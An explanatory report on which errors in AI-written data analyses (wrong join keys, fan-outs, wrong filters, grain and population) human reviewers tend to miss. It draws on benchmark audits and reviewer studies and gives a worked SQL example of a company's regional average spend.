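# Which errors in AI-generated data analyses human reviewers miss most often, and why

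## How AI-generated analyses are reviewed, and which errors reach the reviewer

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can analyze data in response to a question in plain English. For example, a sales manager might ask how much returning customers spent in March. The model writes a program, runs it on the company's data, and returns a number with a paragraph explaining the calculation. The reviewer is the person who checks this response before anyone uses it. Which mistakes the reviewer can miss depends first on which ones remain when the analysis arrives.

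### From a question to a number

The model is given the question and a description of the data, usually the table and column names and perhaps a few sample rows. It then writes code, mostly in Python or in SQL, the standard database query language. Software runs the code and returns the output as text, and the model either writes more code or answers. *BI-AGENT and BI-BENCH* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) used a typical setup of this kind to test models on 100 business questions taken from real dashboards. Its coding tool returns a result or an error message, keeps the variables from earlier rounds, and lets the model continue until it gives an answer. With only that tool, models took about seven rounds per question. On the 410 harder tasks in *DataSpace* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which were assembled from databases, long documents and videos, models averaged from 9 actions per task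 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 25 for MiniMax M3.

In each round, the model chooses which file to use, which column links two tables, which rows to include, and what "returning customer" means. A bad early choice can affect every later step, as *OGDA* (Zhang, Tsang and colleagues, 2026) describes for agents that open the wrong source file. The final result may be a single figure that depends on all of these choices.

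A reviewer may have up to five things to work with: the question, the written account, the code, the result and the source data. Few reviewers use all five. A manager in a chat window often has the question, the account and the result, while a fellow analyst may also read the query and run it again. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes a survey of marketing and sales professionals whose position was like the manager's, but with more help than they would usually get at work. They read plain-language explanations of the AI's code. The researchers told them repeatedly that the AI often makes mistakes and asked them to find some, but still concluded that business professionals could not reliably verify such analyses on their own.

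At the opposite extreme, at least two experts vetted each task for Li and colleagues by solving it from the raw files before they saw the reference answer. They also recorded how they had interpreted the conditions, the units and the treatment of duplicates. Any disagreement sent the task back for repair. This is very thorough, but it means redoing the analysis, which most people turned to the AI to avoid.

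### Loud and silent errors

An error is loud if it causes a crash, an empty result or an absurd number, such as a negative headcount, and silent if it leaves a complete, believable result and no warning. *Fail Loudly* (2026) defines silent errors in nearly the same way, and its audit classified about 70 percent of one agent's failed runs as silent. Whether an error is loud or silent depends partly on the reviewer. A finance director who knows the month's figures would find a revenue total at twice its true value absurd, while someone who joined last week would find it believable.

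Five kinds of error matter most here, and all five can be silent:

- *Wrong join key.* A join combines rows from two tables by matching a column, the key, and with the wrong key the rows pair up with the wrong partners or with none.
- *Fan-out.* A join repeats rows, because one row in the first table matches several in the second, and a sum then counts the same amount more than once.
- *Wrong filter.* A filter is the condition that decides which rows stay in, and a wrong one drops rows that belong or keeps rows that do not.
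- *Wrong grain.* The grain is what one row, or one unit in an average, stands for, and an analysis at the wrong grain might give the average per order when the question concerned the average per customer.
- *Wrong population.* The result describes a different set of people or things from the one in the question, for example account holders instead of all customers.

These errors overlap. A wrong key can cause a fan-out, and a wrong population often comes from a filter or a join that drops unmatched rows. Any of them can also be an omission, such as a filter nobody wrote. In every case, the code is still valid. *LLMs and SQL*, a page of notes from Stanford's database course CS145, warns that a query can run and still be wrong, and gives the example of a misused join that inflates a total.

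### Why few crashes reach the reviewer

Letting a model work in rounds also removes most crashes. When code fails, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again, and the reviewer sees only the version that ran. In *Data Analysis in the Wild*, Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026) built an agent that revises failing code up to three times. It also screens out some empty results, because a further step checks code that did run for signs of trouble, such as a chart with no points or a result of NaN ("not a number"), and can send it back for up to three more revisions.

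Correct answers increased much less. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's fast 2025 model, the step that inspects the output raised the share of question sets answered fully correctly from 36.0 to 37.9 percent, and the step that retries failed code raised it further to 39.3 percent. After both steps, about six in ten sets were still not fully correct.

*SQLBench* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tested models of the ChatGPT and Llama 2 generation on turning questions into SQL queries (text-to-SQL). It separated System Errors, where the database rejects the query, from Result Errors, where the query runs but returns the wrong answer. The stronger models made fewer System Errors but were more prone to Result Errors. When a single model debugged its queries repeatedly, System Errors also fell and Result Errors rose slightly, because many repaired queries now ran but still returned wrong answers.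 These models are long out of date (the best of the main group answered 37 percent of the 200 questions correctly), so the study is good evidence for this mechanism but a poor guide to current error rates.

Blog posts often repeat that only about 3 percent of wrong queries currently raise a warning. The figure comes from the introduction to *ErrorLLM* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reports that syntax errors that raise execution warnings made up 3 percent of all incorrect SQL queries in pilot experiments. The sentence doesn't give the model or dataset, so the figure shouldn't be quoted as the rate for a particular tool. It also counts only errors the database flags, and a person would still notice an empty table or an absurd total that raised no warning. The passage seems to describe queries as the model first wrote them, and a retry loop would remove part of even that 3 percent.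 The figure supports little more than the claim that the share of wrong queries that raise warnings is small.

Error handling can also hide a crash. According to *AIRA* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI-written code, such code tends to catch errors and keep running, for instance by wrapping a step in a handler that discards any error. In a data analysis, this could mean a script that skips rows whose dates it cannot read and totals the rest. *AIRA* relies on engineers' reports about software in general and gives no count for data analyses, so how often this happens in them is an open question.

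Software development also gives an idea of how many errors never reach a reviewer. *Between the Commits* (2026) follows one codebase written entirely by AI, using transcripts of the working sessions. In 15 of 105 episodes of code writing (14.3 percent), the AI introduced a genuine error and corrected it before the code entered the project's permanent record. Studies that start from the permanent record cannot detect those errors, and a person who reviews a finished analysis likewise cannot see errors the AI corrected along the way.

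Some obvious failures reach the reviewer. Li and colleagues examined 136 failures by Grok 4.5, the most accurate model in their test, and found that 13 had ended with no answer, which a reviewer needs no skill to catch. The other 123 came with a submission.

### Which errors models make

In that audit, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the earliest uncorrected mistake that determined the outcome of each failure, and a human researcher checked the proposal against the record of the run. In the largest group, 60 of 136 failures, Grok 4.5 had reached the right result but submitted a table with extra or missing columns. Much of this reflects strict scoring, since the benchmark marks a table wrong for a single extra column, which most reviewers would not mind. Another 11 failures also arose at the output step, mostly from changed formats or rounding.

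The remaining 65 failures are closer to what a reviewer worries about. In nearly half of them, Grok 4.5 misread the task: in 17 it misread what the output should be, including what one row should stand for, and in 13 it misread a condition, a time span or the population. Only five came from errors in carrying out the analysis: two from faulty filter logic, one from a faulty join or removal of duplicates, one from faulty aggregation, and one from matching the wrong records or keys.

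All six models that Li and colleagues tested did worse on tasks that needed a join, by 9.7 to 19.8 percentage points. Grok 4.5 scored 69.0 percent on tasks without a join and 59.3 percent on tasks with one. Since so few of its audited failures came from the join itself, tasks with joins are probably harder in other ways too. The researchers describe the gap but do not claim a cause.

The ranking of errors was different for another model on other data. Hasegawa and colleagues sorted the wrong answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash, running inside their agent, gave to questions about government datasets. Filter errors were the most common, at 32.4 percent, followed by errors in preparing the data, such as misread dates or numbers stored as text, at 23.2 percent. Choosing the wrong table accounted for 4.3 percent. In the typical filter error, the model failed to apply a condition that the question did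 not state. For example, a population table may have rows for men, for women and for the total, so summing all three counts everyone twice. This kind of filter error is also an omission, and it has the same effect on the result as a fan-out.

Hu and colleagues used eleven error categories, including join, filter, aggregation, deduplication and table selection errors. They averaged the results over the large models in their test, which ranged from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick to GPT-5.5. The most common category was missing information, where the output lacked required values, rows or columns. GPT-5.2 assigned the labels by comparing each failed run with a successful one. The tally therefore relies on one model's judgement, whereas Li and colleagues had a person confirm every label.

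Filter errors dominate one count and are rare in another, probably in part because of how the questions were prepared. Hu and colleagues inspected the dashboard behind each question and wrote any hidden filter, such as "since 2007", into the wording. Li and colleagues had their experts repair or discard ambiguous tasks. Both steps are sensible for a benchmark, which needs one right answer, but they remove the cases in which a model must guess an unstated condition. Managers' questions aren't cleaned up in this way, so unstated filters and unclear populations are likely to be more common in ordinary work than either benchmark suggests.

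Error counts also depend on how a study labels an analysis that contains several mistakes. These studies mostly give each analysis a single label. Li and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues, choose the earliest mistake that mattered. In *SQLBench*, Zhang and colleagues checked tables, then columns, joins, filters and calculations, so a query with a wrong table and a wrong filter counted only as a table error. Rules like these undercount mistakes that come later in an analysis.

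Some apparent errors come from the benchmark rather than the model. In *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, Jin, Choi and colleagues report an annotation error rate of 52.8 percent for BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. The faults they count include wrong reference answers and ambiguous questions. *SQLBench* adapted its questions from BIRD and had at least two people check each one, but it may still have inherited some of these faults.

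### Errors made and errors missed

None of these counts involved a reviewer. They record how often a model makes an error of some type, which is a separate matter from how often a person overlooks it. The errors that end up in someone's decision depend on both:

errors that get through = errors present × (1 − catch rate)

The number of errors that get past review depends on how common each error is and on its catch rate, the share of reviewers who point it out. Suppose, as an invented example, that among 1,000 analyses 100 have a wrong filter and 20 have a fan-out, and that reviewers catch 70 percent of the wrong filters and 20 percent of the fan-outs. Then 30 wrong filters and 16 fan-outs get through. Reviewers miss a larger share of the fan-outs, but a reader is more likely to run into a wrong filter. A company deciding what to train its reviewers on would want the catch rate, while a reader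 wondering how a published figure might be wrong would want the number of each error that gets through.

Researchers measure catch rates using either seeded or naturally occurring errors. They plant seeded errors on purpose, for example by swapping the join key in a correct analysis and showing the result to fifty people. They know exactly what is wrong, and every reviewer sees the same mistake, but planted errors may be cruder or subtler than the ones models make. Naturally occurring errors are the model's own, but someone has to work out the right answer first, and rare types turn up too seldom to measure. In the audit of Grok 4.5, only one of 136 failures was a faulty join or deduplication step, which is too few to estimate a catch rate for joins even if a hundred reviewers had read every case.

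Catch rates are imprecise in either kind of study when there are few reviewers. If 10 of 20 people spot an error, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent, so two error types with measured rates of 40 and 60 percent in a study of that size may have the same true rate. A catch rate also doesn't measure false alarms. A reviewer who objects to every analysis would have a perfect catch rate, so a good experiment includes some correct analyses.

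Catch rates also depend on what counts as catching an error. An experiment that counts any expression of doubt will report higher rates than one that requires the right number at the end, even with the same reviewers and the same errors. A reviewer may notice that a total looks too high without finding the join that inflated it, or may find the join and replace it with another wrong one. The cause can also lie well before the step where the error becomes visible. In the audit by Li and colleagues, 74 answers had the wrong number of columns. Of these, 58 went wrong at the output step and the other 16 earlier, for example in reading the question or in the computation. Reviewers can also introduce errors by "fixing" figures that were correct. Hong and colleagues found a similar problem in language models, which tend to break a correct query when told to correct it.

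## What each error does to the result: a worked example

An invented company has ten registered customers, five in the North and five in the South. Its sales manager asks an AI model for the average March spend per registered customer in each region. Changing one or two lines of code is enough to produce each of the five silent errors.

| Region | Customer | Completed March orders ($) | Spend ($) |
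|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 100 and 60 | 160 |
| North | 2 | 50 and 30 | 80 |
| North | 3 | 120 | 120 |
| North | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| North | 5 | none | 0 |
| South | 6 | 150 and 50 | 200 |
| South | 7 | 100 | 100 |
| South | 8 | none (one refunded order of 100) | 0 |
| South | 9 | none | 0 |
| South | 10 | none | 0 |

The North's customers spent $400 and the South's spent $300. Each region has five registered customers, so the correct averages are $400 ÷ 5 = $80 and $300 ÷ 5 = $60 per customer. The manager did not mention refunds, but suppose the company's reports always leave them out.

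This SQL query gives the correct answer:

```sql
SELECT c.region,
       SUM(o.amount) / COUNT(DISTINCT c.customer_id) AS avg_spend
FROM customers c
LEFT JOIN orders o
       ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
      AND o.status = 'completed'
      AND o.order_month = '2026-03'
GROUP BY c.region;
```

The customers table has one row per customer and the orders table one row per order. An ordinary (inner) join would keep only customers who have a matching order, while a left join keeps all customers. According to the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the result of a left join has at least one row for every row of the first table. Customer 5, who has no orders, therefore stays in the result, with blanks for the order details. Customer 1 has two orders and takes up two rows, so the query has to count distinct customer numbers to get five.

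### Rows kept or dropped by mistake

If the model leaves out the line about status, customer 8's refunded $100 counts as spending. The South's total becomes $400 and its average $80, the same as the North's. This is a wrong filter caused by an omission. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026), which proposes holding AI-written queries to a company's approved definitions, gives a similar example from car dealerships, in which a figure for repairs that customers paid for also includes warranty work and the dealer's own internal jobs.

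A filter can also drop rows that nobody meant to exclude. SQL treats a comparison with a blank cell as neither true nor false, and a filter keeps only the rows for which its condition is true. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) shows three queries that most people would take to mean "the rows of one table that are not in the other". On the same two tiny tables with blanks in them, the queries return no rows, two rows and one row. In the invented company, suppose the model writes the condition as "status is not 'refunded'", and a clerk left the status of customer 3's order blank. The filter drops that order even though nobody refunded it, and the North's average falls to 280 ÷ 5 = 56, below the South's.

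The wrong-population error needs even less of a change. All the conditions from the correct query are still here, but two of them have moved:

```sql
SELECT c.region,
       SUM(o.amount) / COUNT(DISTINCT c.customer_id) AS avg_spend
FROM customers c
LEFT JOIN orders o
       ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE o.status = 'completed'
  AND o.order_month = '2026-03'
GROUP BY c.region;
```

Conditions after ON decide which orders the database attaches to a customer. Conditions after WHERE filter the rows after the join. Here, the WHERE condition removes customers 5, 9 and 10, whose status is blank, and customer 8, whose only order has the wrong status. The totals are still 400 and 300, but the query now divides them by four and two. The averages become 100 and 150, which are per buyer instead of per registered customer.

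A blog post from the database company EnterpriseDB shows the same effect with one table holding the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and another holding 1 and 2. A left join returns three rows when the condition "at most 2" comes after ON, but two when it comes after WHERE.

Models also lose rows by choosing an inner join. *Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* (2025), which presents a method for checking AI-written queries, includes a case in which a model used an inner join between a table of schools and a table of SAT scores, which would have excluded every school without scores. Zhang, Miao and Wang (2026), in *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design*, measured such a loss on a chemistry database. The correct query counts 498 connections for one atom. Adding two unnecessary joins, to the tables of bonds and molecules, cuts the count to 377. Both queries select the atom with the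 same condition, but the second loses nearly a quarter of the connections because they have no matching row at some point in the added joins.

### Averages over the wrong unit

For the wrong-grain error, the model replaces the division in the first query with `AVG(o.amount)`, which averages over rows. Each row with an amount is an order. The North has six completed orders and the South has three, so the results are 400 ÷ 6 = 66.67 and 300 ÷ 3 = 100.

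The correct average is the product of three quantities:

spend per registered customer = share who bought × orders per buyer × average order

- North: 0.8 × 1.5 × 66.67 = 80
- South: 0.4 × 1.5 × 100 = 60

Counting only buyers leaves out the first factor, and averaging per order leaves out the first two. The average buyer in the South spends 50% more than the average buyer in the North, but the North has twice as many buyers, so the ranking depends on whether the calculation includes people who bought nothing. The figures 100 and 150 would be right for a question about spending per buyer, and 66.67 and 100 would be right for one about spending per order.

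Counting can go wrong in the same way. Pillai gives the example of a query that counts each line on a repair order as a separate order. In the invented company, a model that wrote `COUNT(*)` instead of counting distinct customers would divide by the number of joined rows. The North has seven of these, made up of six orders and a blank row for customer 5. The South has six, made up of three orders and blank rows for customers 8, 9 and 10. The averages would be 57.14 in the North and 50 in the South, but they would not be meaningful because the rows counted are a mixture of orders and customers.

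Errors of this kind may be common. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), which tests a system that writes queries for Oracle databases, reports 174 queries that ran but returned the wrong result, against 13 that failed to run. The researchers estimate that 60 to 70 percent of the 174 grouped the data wrongly or aggregated at the wrong grain, and that wrong join keys and wrong filters account for 15 to 20 percent each. These are rough estimates for one system, and they differ sharply from the audit by Li and colleagues, where faulty aggregation was rare.

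### How a join counts money twice

Suppose the manager first wanted to know which carrier delivered each order, then dropped the idea, and the model left the parcels table in the query:

```sql
SELECT c.region,
       SUM(o.amount) / COUNT(DISTINCT c.customer_id) AS avg_spend
FROM customers c
LEFT JOIN orders o
       ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
      AND o.status = 'completed'
      AND o.order_month = '2026-03'
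LEFT JOIN parcels p
       ON p.order_id = o.order_id
GROUP BY c.region;
```

The company sent customer 3's $120 order and customer 6's $150 order in two parcels each, and every other order in one. The join produces one row per parcel, and each row carries the full amount of its order. The sum is therefore each amount multiplied by its number of parcels:

- North: 100 + 60 + 50 + 30 + (2 × 120) + 40 = 520, and 520 ÷ 5 = 104
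- South: (2 × 150) + 50 + 100 = 450, and 450 ÷ 5 = 90

DISTINCT keeps the number of customers at five but does not correct the sum. If the company had sent every order in one parcel, the query would return 80 and 60, and its error would stay hidden until the first split delivery.

Aref and colleagues give an even smaller example. Jane places one $1,000 order for a laptop and a phone. A query that joins orders to their items to calculate her spending on electronics returns $2,000. They call such mistakes "easy to make and hard to spot", but this is a judgement from experience with query languages, not a measured catch rate.

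`SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)` is a tempting but unreliable repair. It gives the right answer for the invented company only because no two orders within a region have the same amount. If customer 4 had spent $50 instead of $40, the North's total should be 410, but the query would count the two $50 orders once and return 360. A sound repair sums or removes the repeated rows before the join, so that each order matches at most one row.

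The effect grows when both tables have several rows per customer. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (Karayannidis, 2026), which proposes a way to prove data pipelines correct before they run, describes an AI agent asked for total revenue and total units. The agent joins a table with one row per order line to a table with one row per shipment, using only the customer number. A customer with three order lines and four shipments then yields twelve rows, since every line pairs with every shipment. The query counts each order line's revenue four times and each shipment's units three times. If the true figures were $60 and 5 units, it would report $240 and 15 units. Revenue per unit would also be wrong, at $16 instead of $12, because the two totals grew by different factors.

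Database specialists call this a fan trap. *Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) gives a rule that predicts it from the table descriptions alone. The paper defines a table's grain as the smallest set of columns that identifies a row. In its example, one table has a row for each customer, sales channel and date, and the other has a row for each customer, product and date. Joining them on customer and date produces a table whose grain is customer, channel, product and date. That grain is finer than either original table's, so each original row can appear several times. The query then groups the result back to one row per customer and date, so it has the layout the engineer wanted, but both totals are inflated.

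Tables that keep history cause fan-outs too. In some customer tables, each change to a customer's details adds a new row and leaves the old one in place. A query that ignores the dates on those rows matches each order to every version of the customer. If customer 6 had changed address within the South, the $200 would count twice, and the South's average would be 500 ÷ 5 = 100, ahead of the North's 80.

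Karayannidis reports two production bugs that came from misreading such histories. One pipeline had to find the customers affected by a changed address, but it searched all past versions of the customer table and so included people who had moved away. Another received a complete new copy of every order each day and kept the latest record of each order line, so lines deleted from an order stayed in the data. It should have kept only the latest copy of each order. Experienced engineers made both mistakes, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 repeated both when given the same written requirements and table descriptions. Two cases are too few to estimate how often a strong model makes these errors.

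### Money credited to the wrong customer

Now suppose the customers table also has an account number left over from an old billing system. For eight customers it equals the customer number. Customers 1 and 6 have each other's. If the model matches orders to `c.account_no` instead of `c.customer_id`, customer 1's $160 goes to the South and customer 6's $200 goes to the North:

- North: 200 + 80 + 120 + 40 = 440, and 440 ÷ 5 = 88
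- South: 160 + 100 = 260, and 260 ÷ 5 = 52

Every order still matches a customer, and no order appears twice. The grand total is still $700, and the company-wide average is still $70 per customer. Only the split between the regions is wrong. If customers 1 and 2, who are both in the North, had swapped numbers instead, the answer would be the correct $80 and $60, even though two customers' records would be wrong.

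A wrong key can also drop or duplicate orders. If some account numbers matched no customer, their orders would be missing from the result and the total would fall. If several customers shared one account number, as members of a family might, the join would repeat each order on that account once for each of those customers.

### Two loud errors

If the model types `o.amuont`, the database has no column of that name and returns an error message with no figures. *EcoTable* (2026), which studies how models combine tables from large collections, reports an example from its own tests in which the code splits a column called Full_Address and then refers to a column called Address that does not exist. If the model can retry, the manager will probably never see such a crash.

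The other error is that the model reads amounts in the orders table as dollars when they are stored in cents. It reports an average order of $8,000 in the North and $6,000 in the South, but the company's largest order was $150, so anyone who has seen an order will notice the mistake.

Pillai argues that a silently wrong answer is worse than an execution error because it looks authoritative. The cents error is an extreme example, since it makes both figures a hundred times too large. The ranking and the ratio of four to three are still correct, however, so a manager who wanted only to know which region spends more per customer would get the right answer.

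### The results side by side

| Case | What changes | North ($) | South ($) | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct query | nothing | 80 | 60 | North ahead by 20 |
| Refund kept (wrong filter) | South's total is 400 | 80 | 80 | gap erased |
| Only buyers counted (wrong population) | divisors are 4 and 2 | 100 | 150 | ranking reversed |
| Average per order (wrong grain) | divisors are 6 and 3 | 66.67 | 100 | ranking reversed |
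| Orders joined to parcels (fan-out) | totals are 520 and 450 | 104 | 90 | gap shrinks to 14 |
| Orders matched on account number (wrong key) | totals are 440 and 260 | 88 | 52 | gap grows to 36 |
| Misspelled column (loud) | the query fails | no result | no result | none to compare |
| Amounts read in cents (loud) | totals are 40,000 and 30,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 | same ranking and ratio, gap of 2,000 |

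The last column depends on these ten customers as much as on the type of error. If customer 3's order had shipped in one parcel, the fan-out would have inflated only the South, reversing the ranking to 80 against 90. If the refund had belonged to a customer in the North, keeping it would have widened the gap to 40. Wrong populations and wrong grains reverse the ranking here because the South has few buyers, who each spend a lot. If the same share of customers in each region had bought something, counting only buyers would raise both averages by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

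Errors can also combine. If the model adds the parcels table with an inner join instead of a left join, the query also drops customers without a completed order, because they have no matching parcel. It then divides the inflated totals of 520 and 450 by four and two, and returns 130 and 225. A reviewer who corrects only the repeated orders will get 100 and 150, which still puts the wrong region first.

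## The view that reviewers miss errors whose results look plausible

One explanation for missed errors is that reviewers compare the result with what they expected and read the code or data only if the result surprises them. On this view, the type of error matters only through the size of its effect. A fan-out in a join that adds 5 percent to a total would be as hard to catch as a wrong filter that adds 5 percent, because a reviewer who sees nothing odd in the total wouldn't check the join or the filter.

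### Who argues this way

Teams that run data agents inside AI companies describe their worst failures in similar terms. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude handles 95 percent of the company's business analytics queries with about 95 percent accuracy. Its data team says it has no robust solution yet for the silent failure, in which a wrong answer "looks plausible and is used without objection". The team puts a footer under each answer with the type of source, the age of the data and the owner. A person must approve anything meant for the company's leaders, and a daily test compares key figures with a trusted dashboard. None of these checks fully catches silent failures. An accuracy of 95 percent means that about one answer in twenty is wrong, but it doesn't show how many of those errors anyone noticed.

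*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) lists many-to-many joins (a cause of fan-outs), filters applied at the wrong stage of a query and unhandled blanks as common failures that "can silently invalidate results". Like the agent that Hasegawa and colleagues built, OpenAI's agent tries again when an intermediate result looks wrong, for example when it has no rows, so reviewers should see fewer of the errors that are easiest to spot.

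Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, argue that silent failures are dangerous because they look like normal completions, so users have little reason to suspect them. They imagine an analyst who wants to know in which region active customers brought in the most revenue on average during the previous quarter, with trial accounts left out. The agent confidently names a region, but its query may have summed revenue instead of averaging it, included the trial accounts, or matched customers by name instead of by a stable identifier. The answer is only a region's name, so the analyst has no number that might look too high.

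To measure how often a right answer comes from a wrong query, they also ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 100 questions from the BIRD benchmark with three different prompts. A program compared each query with the benchmark's reference query. Between 46 and 59 percent of the correct answers came from queries that failed this comparison. A reviewer who judges only the result would see nothing wrong in these cases, as with the fan-out in the worked example, which would stay hidden until the first split delivery.

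The true share is probably lower, because the program can reject a valid query that is written differently from BIRD's reference query, and some of the reference queries are wrong. Each prompt produced only 20 to 24 correct answers, so the margins of error are wide. The experiment had no human reviewers.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about ordinary chatbot answers. They had people evaluate several chatbots over three rounds of tasks. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-written wrong answers pass. "Plausible" here describes how an answer reads, not whether a figure is the right size. A data analysis can be plausible in both senses, with a believable number and fluent text around it.

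None of these authors claims that the type of error is irrelevant. That would follow only if reviewers looked no further than the resulting number, and the accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI are based on experience with the companies' own tools, without measured catch rates.

### An expected range

A simple rule makes the view precise enough to test. Each reviewer has a lowest and a highest value that they would accept, and they flag a result *x* when

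*x* < lowest or *x* > highest

The catch rate for an error is then the share of reviewers whose range excludes the wrong figure.

Suppose the sales manager in the worked example would accept any average from $40 to $120 per customer. The correct answers, 80 and 60, pass. The manager flags the error of reading cents as dollars, which gives 8,000 and 6,000. Four of the five silent errors pass: the refund, the average per order, the fan-out and the wrong join key. The manager flags the fifth, the wrong population, only because it gives 150 for the South. Its figure for the North, 100, is also wrong but is within the range.

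Under this rule, a type of error has no fixed catch rate. The fan-out in the example passes review because the company split only two orders into two parcels each. If every order had gone out in two parcels, both averages would have doubled, to 160 and 120, and the manager would have flagged the North's average. An experiment that plants one fan-out and one filter error could therefore make fan-outs look easy or hard to catch, depending on the size of each error.

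Much also depends on what the manager expects. Besides the broad range, the manager might have a separate range for each region, or know that the North usually leads, or remember that total spending in March was $700. The last check works only if the manager can see the totals behind the averages. The correct answer passes all four checks, and the errors fare as follows:

| Error | Both averages from 40 to 120 | North 70 to 90, South 50 to 70 | North ahead | Total of $700 |
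|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund kept (wrong filter) | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| Only buyers counted (wrong population) | caught | caught | caught | missed |
| Average per order (wrong grain) | missed | caught | caught | missed |
| Orders joined to parcels (fan-out) | missed | caught | missed | caught |
| Orders matched on account number (wrong key) | missed | missed | missed | missed |
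| Amounts read in cents (loud) | caught | caught | missed | caught |

The refund makes both averages 80, so any single range that accepts the correct answers also accepts 80. To catch the error, the manager needs to know something specifically about the South. The wrong key passes every check because it moves modest sums between the regions and doesn't change the total. It would be easier to catch if the two customers with swapped numbers had spent very different amounts.

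Narrower ranges catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. If the South had a good month and its true average rose to $75, a manager who expected $50 to $70 would flag a correct result.

### What made 22 analysts suspicious

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 analysts at a large software company think aloud as they checked AI-written analyses. The AI is now several generations old, but it did make the errors itself. The researchers ran GPT-4 on 660 questions that data scientists had written about public datasets and sampled 50 of the harder questions that it got wrong. Code Interpreter, OpenAI's data analysis tool at the time, also got 22 of those 50 wrong. The final set had eight flawed analyses and two correct ones.

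The researchers told the analysts that an intern had used an AI assistant and was unsure of the result. The analysts could read the AI's explanation and code, and sort and filter the original data and the tables from each intermediate step. The researchers put an error in a warm-up task to make the analysts vigilant.

Some of the analysts' suspicions fit the expected-range rule well. One analyst thought that "2800 flights felt like a lot" for a single day and went back to the AI's procedure. Another knew that *Jurassic World* is not a Bollywood film. A third saw an average that was not a number and traced it to a wrong column name. A fourth did quick mental arithmetic, found an unexpected number of rows in a merged table, and doubted an analysis that was correct.

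However, in 41 of the 52 checks that Gu and colleagues recorded, the analyst started with the AI's explanation and code rather than with surprise at a number, and several found errors there. Two noticed from the explanation that the AI had filtered the flights in the wrong order. On another question about flights, one of them worked out the necessary steps independently and saw that the AI had skipped an average. This is evidence against the strict version of the view, at least for people who have agreed to spend 40 minutes looking for mistakes. The evidence is weaker for a manager who receives a figure between two meetings.

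The appendix to the study makes it possible to count the misses. In 11 of the 39 checks of flawed analyses, the analyst noticed no issue, although in one of these the time ran out. Eight of the 11 misses came from three tasks:

- Three of six analysts missed that the AI had compared the cheapest single fares, when the goal was to find the time of day with the lowest average fare.
- Three of five missed percentages that the AI had calculated in the wrong direction (one of the three ran out of time).
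- Two of four missed that the AI had counted the units customers returned instead of the number of different products.

All four analysts who checked a list of top-rated Nivea products noticed some issue with it. The AI had left out the brand "Nivea Men", which anyone could see by scrolling through the data.

The three most-missed errors all give ordinary-looking results. One analyst who checked the percentages said that seeing them add up to 100 would be reassuring at a glance. They did, but across the languages within a genre, and the researchers wanted them to add up across genres. The record of that check lists no issue noticed. The question's wording arguably allowed the AI's reading, although the analysts also had a fuller description of the goal. But all three errors also concern what the AI counted or averaged, so the study cannot show whether analysts missed them because the results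 were believable or because the calculations were hard to follow. Gu and colleagues did not vary the size of the errors.

Analysts noticed an issue in 28 of the 39 flawed analyses, or 72 percent, but also in 6 of the 13 checks of correct analyses. They sometimes dropped a concern after looking further, and a concern could be about something other than the real mistake. The 72 percent is therefore an upper limit on the catch rate in this study.

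### Do people catch larger errors more often?

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did vary the size of the errors. They built an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 videos themselves, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed with each, from 1 to 5. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, each at least two points from the original. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted scores.

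An expert caught a planted error by giving it an agreement rating of 1 or 2. The catch rate rose with the size of the gap:

| Gap between the planted score and the AI's original score | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

Across all 26 planted errors, the experts' catch rate was 44 percent, and they wrongly objected to 10 percent of the scores the AI got right. The direction of the error also mattered, but less than its size. The experts caught 51 percent of scores that were too generous and 40 percent of those that were too harsh. Because the 26 errors were spread over three sizes, each rate in the table depends on a small number of videos and qualities.

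The expected-range view predicts the increase, but it does not easily explain why the experts still let 45 percent of errors pass when the gap was four points, the largest that a five-point scale allows. One reason may be that the experts' own scores often differed from the AI's original score, so a planted score could be closer to an expert's opinion than the gap suggests. The experts agreed with one another only moderately when they scored alone.

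The experts also did not reliably act on the errors they spotted. They revised 21 percent of their own ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17 percent where it was correct.

This setting differs greatly from data analysis. Scores ran from 1 to 5, so everyone knew what a large gap was, whereas a regional sales average has no fixed limits. The experts also had no code or joins to follow. Most importantly, every expert had scored every item before seeing the AI's score, so they all had an expectation, which many people who receive an AI-written analysis lack. The experiment supports the claim that people catch larger errors more often, but its percentages do not apply to data analysis.

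### Stopping when the number fits

Selective scrutiny is the tendency to check surprising results closely and to stop checking once a result matches expectations. Because of it, reviewers can miss an error even when they open the code.

The combined error at the end of the worked example, with its repeated orders and missing customers, shows how fixing one error can hide another. A reviewer who expects averages of 40 to 120 sees that 130 and 225 are too high and starts looking. If the reviewer restores the missing customers first, the averages fall to 104 and 90. Both are now in the expected range, so the reviewer stops, and the repeated orders stay in. A reviewer who removes the repeated orders first gets 100 and 150, sees that 150 is still too high, and keeps looking. The two reviewers have the same skills and expectations, but only the second is likely to reach the correct averages of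 80 and 60.

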